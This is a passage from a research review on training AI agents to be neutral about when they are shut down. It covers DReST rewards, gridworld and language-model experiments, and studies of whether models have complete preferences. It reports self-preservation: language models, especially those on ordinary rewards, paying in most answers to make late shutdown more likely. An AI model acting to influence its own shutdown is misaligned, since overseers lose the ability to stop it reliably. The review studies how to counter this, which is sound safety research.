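Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward rule called DReST that trains agents to satisfy POST. The agent plays the same environment many times and can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In round i, its reward is

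λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × s/m,

where s is its score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, n is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run. The other factor penalizes any length that the agent has chosen more often than an even split would give. For example, let λ be 0.9, with two lengths available. If the agent chose the long run in three of the first four rounds, the factor in round five is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. Since the agent can't remember its choices, it can't alternate deliberately, and it does best by randomizing.

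The experiments use two measures, each with a maximum of 1 when two lengths are available. The randomness score, called NEUTRALITY in the papers, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each half the time. The usefulness score is the average fraction the agent achieves of the best possible result for the length it chooses. Thorstad's agent can therefore score 1 on both while collecting far fewer coins than it could.

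The first experiments used simple agents in small gridworlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks and tested them in new gridworlds. With the two training algorithms they tried, the DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on randomness, while agents trained on an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents were also more useful in the new gridworlds, scoring 0.74 with both algorithms, while the ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64. The ordinary agents had been more useful in the training gridworlds, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomizing reduced overfitting.

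They also trained language models, but later found that their early results were partly due to the order of the options. In October 2026 they reported new experiments with larger models and randomized order. In the updated *Towards shutdownable agents*, a typical prompt describes a task such as analysing a dataset. The model can produce an analysis that scores 5 or 3 and shut down after 50,000 timesteps, or produce one that scores 9 or 7 and shut down after 100,000. DReST rewards it for randomizing between the analyses that score 5 and 9 and for avoiding the other two.

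On 500 new prompts, all four models almost always chose the better result for whichever length they picked, with usefulness scores of at least 0.99. Their randomness scores rose sharply. A model that randomized evenly would have a randomness score of about 0.90, because the estimate uses only eight answers per prompt.

The researchers then tested whether the models would accept a lower score at each shutdown time to make late shutdown more likely. Doing so raised the expected score, but a neutral agent would always refuse. A second set of prompts offered smaller gains in expected score. The table compares models trained on an ordinary reward with models trained on DReST.

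| Model | Randomness, ordinary / DReST | Pays to influence shutdown, ordinary / DReST | Pays for a small gain, ordinary / DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 / 0.80 | 87% / 68% | 71% / 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 / 0.76 | 98% / 93% | 91% / 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 / 0.65 | 86% / 66% | 76% / 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 / 0.88 | 94% / 75% | 93% / 71% |

The randomness scores are good evidence of a gap in the models' preferences. The models randomized between a short run that scored 3 and a long run that scored 6, and did the same with other pairs of scores. If their preferences were complete, the extra score would have to offset the difference in length exactly in prompt after prompt. When two runs were the same length, the models reliably preferred the one with the higher score. These choices resemble a sweetening test, although the scores varied between tasks rather than within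 one.

Habits about labels or positions seem to explain little of the apparent randomness. Cullen and colleagues checked for them by comparing answers to the same prompt with the options in the same order, and almost all the randomness remained. Such habits were a plausible cause because *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) finds that leading models sample badly even from simple distributions. For example, models asked to write a multiple-choice question tend to make C the right answer.

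The payment results are weaker, since after DReST training the models still paid to influence shutdown in 66 to 93 per cent of answers on the main test. Thornley expects competent agents to follow the principle about shifts without special training, so a model with the gap should refuse to pay. These models acquired most of the gap but only a little of the neutrality, which gives limited support to Thornley's expectation. However, they are small, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and more capable models might follow the principle better.

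The training did more than add noise. Noise alone would move the share of payments towards 50 per cent but not past it, whereas Qwen3-14B's share on the small-gain prompts fell from 71 per cent to 45. The models still took the action in at least 95 per cent of cases where it improved the score at one shutdown time without lowering it at the other.

All of this concerns written descriptions of shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test agents in more realistic settings by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of their work on other tasks.

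### Measuring completeness in language models

Designers who want an AI to have gaps in its preferences have to train for them, but ordinary language models might have gaps anyway. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order reversed and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

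Mazeika and colleagues use the average confidence with which a model chooses as a proxy for completeness. Larger models were more decisive and more consistent across wordings of the same comparison, which the researchers interpret as emerging completeness. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, with the largest showing them in less than 1 per cent of sampled trios.

Decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness in the sense used in the money-pump debate. A model that is indifferent between two outcomes has complete preferences about them but will score low if it answers at random. A model with a preferential gap, meaning it neither prefers one outcome nor is indifferent between them, will score high if it always picks the same one. Researchers can't distinguish indifference from a gap using only forced choices between A and B. They also need to offer a slightly improved version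 of one option, as in Thornley's test with the two jobs.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and the fit improved with size. This might seem to rule out gaps, but their statistical model is flexible enough to hide some. It gives each outcome an average utility and its own amount of random variation. Take the two law jobs A and A+ and the orchestra job B:

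- A and A+ have average utilities of 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3.
- B has an average utility of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10.

The statistical model then predicts that someone will choose A+ over A about 99 per cent of the time, and will choose B over A and A+ over B about 52 per cent of the time each. An agent that has a gap between law and music and settles it by tossing a coin would choose this way. The fitted utility function would represent the gap as noise in the value of the orchestra job.

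Adding a better orchestra job, B+, would expose the problem. With so much random variation in both orchestra jobs, a one-point improvement would make B+ beat B only about 53 per cent of the time. If the average for B+ were raised enough for it to beat B reliably, the statistical model would predict that B+ almost always beats the law jobs too. A test for gaps therefore needs improved versions of both options.

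The exchange-rate experiment in *Utility Engineering* comes closer to such a test because it varies the quantities of different goods. For example, the paper calculates that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. But it derives these rates from smooth utility curves, which would produce an exact rate even if a model had no settled preference over a wide range of quantities. The paper's experiment on delayed payments likewise estimates the exact sum at which a model is indifferent between waiting and taking $1,000 now, and the main analysis omits models that gave inconsistent answers.

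### Later studies of the same models' choices

Chawla, Thompson and Young (*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, 2026) provide evidence that some models don't have a single ranking. They asked seven models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one dilemma, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

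Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time, it must choose X over Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it has a preferential gap violates this condition. If it always chooses A+ over A and chooses A over B half the time, it should always choose A+ over B, but it does so only half the time. The models' violations were too large to be explained by one ranking with the same kind of noise on every item, even when the wording and order were held fixed. The violations don't rule out the statistical model in *Utility Engineering*, which allows some outcomes to be much noisier than others.

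Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several complete rankings and uses one for each answer. A mixture of the pay and music rankings would behave exactly like the coin-tossing agent. Such a model has a preferential gap on Thornley's behavioural definition. It is also exploitable if it draws a new ranking at each step. If each ranking is equally likely, it would give up A for B and then B for A- in one in four runs through the single-souring tree.

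The estimates vary widely across models and topics. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of about five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one. Gemma needed about three for jokes. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five for city populations, which have correct answers, so extra rankings don't always reflect conflicting values. Some may come from ignorance or different ways of guessing.

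Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, support the earlier finding of coherent choices but question its importance. For seven models, a single utility ranking correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices they hadn't used to fit it. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, translation or other piece of work won a competition. Judges favoured work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2 per cent of decided cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. Directly telling the models to make an effort raised the corresponding figure to 77 per cent, so they were able to do better work. A model's complete ranking of written outcomes therefore need not guide what it does elsewhere.

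Rankings can also depend on the type of question asked. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave six models descriptions of what a user wanted from a flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function in dollars could reproduce their judgments across types of question. The models were judging on someone else's behalf, so the results don't reveal gaps in their own preferences, but they show that a ranking inferred from one type of question may not carry over to another.

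### What could be making models more decisive

The money-pump argument implies that AI systems will lose the gaps in their preferences because gaps lead to losses. The trend Mazeika and colleagues found is compatible with this but doesn't specifically support it, because they compared finished models of different sizes and didn't vary how often the models had faced exploitative trades. Testing whether exploitation removes gaps would require training otherwise identical models with and without such trades, then checking for gaps using improved versions of both options.

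Training on ordinary rewards can make a model's choices more decisive even when no one leads it through a money pump. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on task score alone lowered the randomness scores of all four language models, with Qwen3-14B's falling from 0.23 to 0.03. The reward put short and long runs on one numerical scale, and choosing the higher-scoring one every time earned the most. Thornley notes that in the standard setting for reinforcement learning, where an agent can always tell what state it is in, there is always an optimal policy that involves no randomness. Training the same models with DReST raised their randomness scores, so the effect depends on what the designer rewards.

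Training on human judgments may add to this pressure. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people giving these judgments usually have to prefer one answer and can't call the two incomparable. A model trained on such data gets no examples of declining to rank. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found behaviour that fits this explanation. They gave four models incomplete information about someone's preferences and asked questions that the information couldn't settle. The models often answered anyway. When neither of two bundles of goods was better item by item, all four almost always favoured the bundle with the single best item, even when it contained only 1 item and the other contained 20.

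In another task, however, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to make the opposite mistake, calling two items incomparable when the stated preferences ranked them. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize unanswerable questions, but led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose it for answerable ones too. The study didn't compare models before and after training on human judgments, so it can't show that this training caused the mistakes.

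Models may also copy preferences from the people whose writing they learn from. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest that shared training text causes this. If so, models could acquire similar and fairly complete rankings without ever having lost anything because of gaps in their preferences. But the text comes from millions of people who disagree, and Chawla and colleagues think this may be why one model appears to use several rankings when it answers moral dilemmas. Describing human answers to the same dilemmas also took the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings. Imitation could therefore remove gaps if a model learns one consistent point of view, or preserve them if it switches among many.
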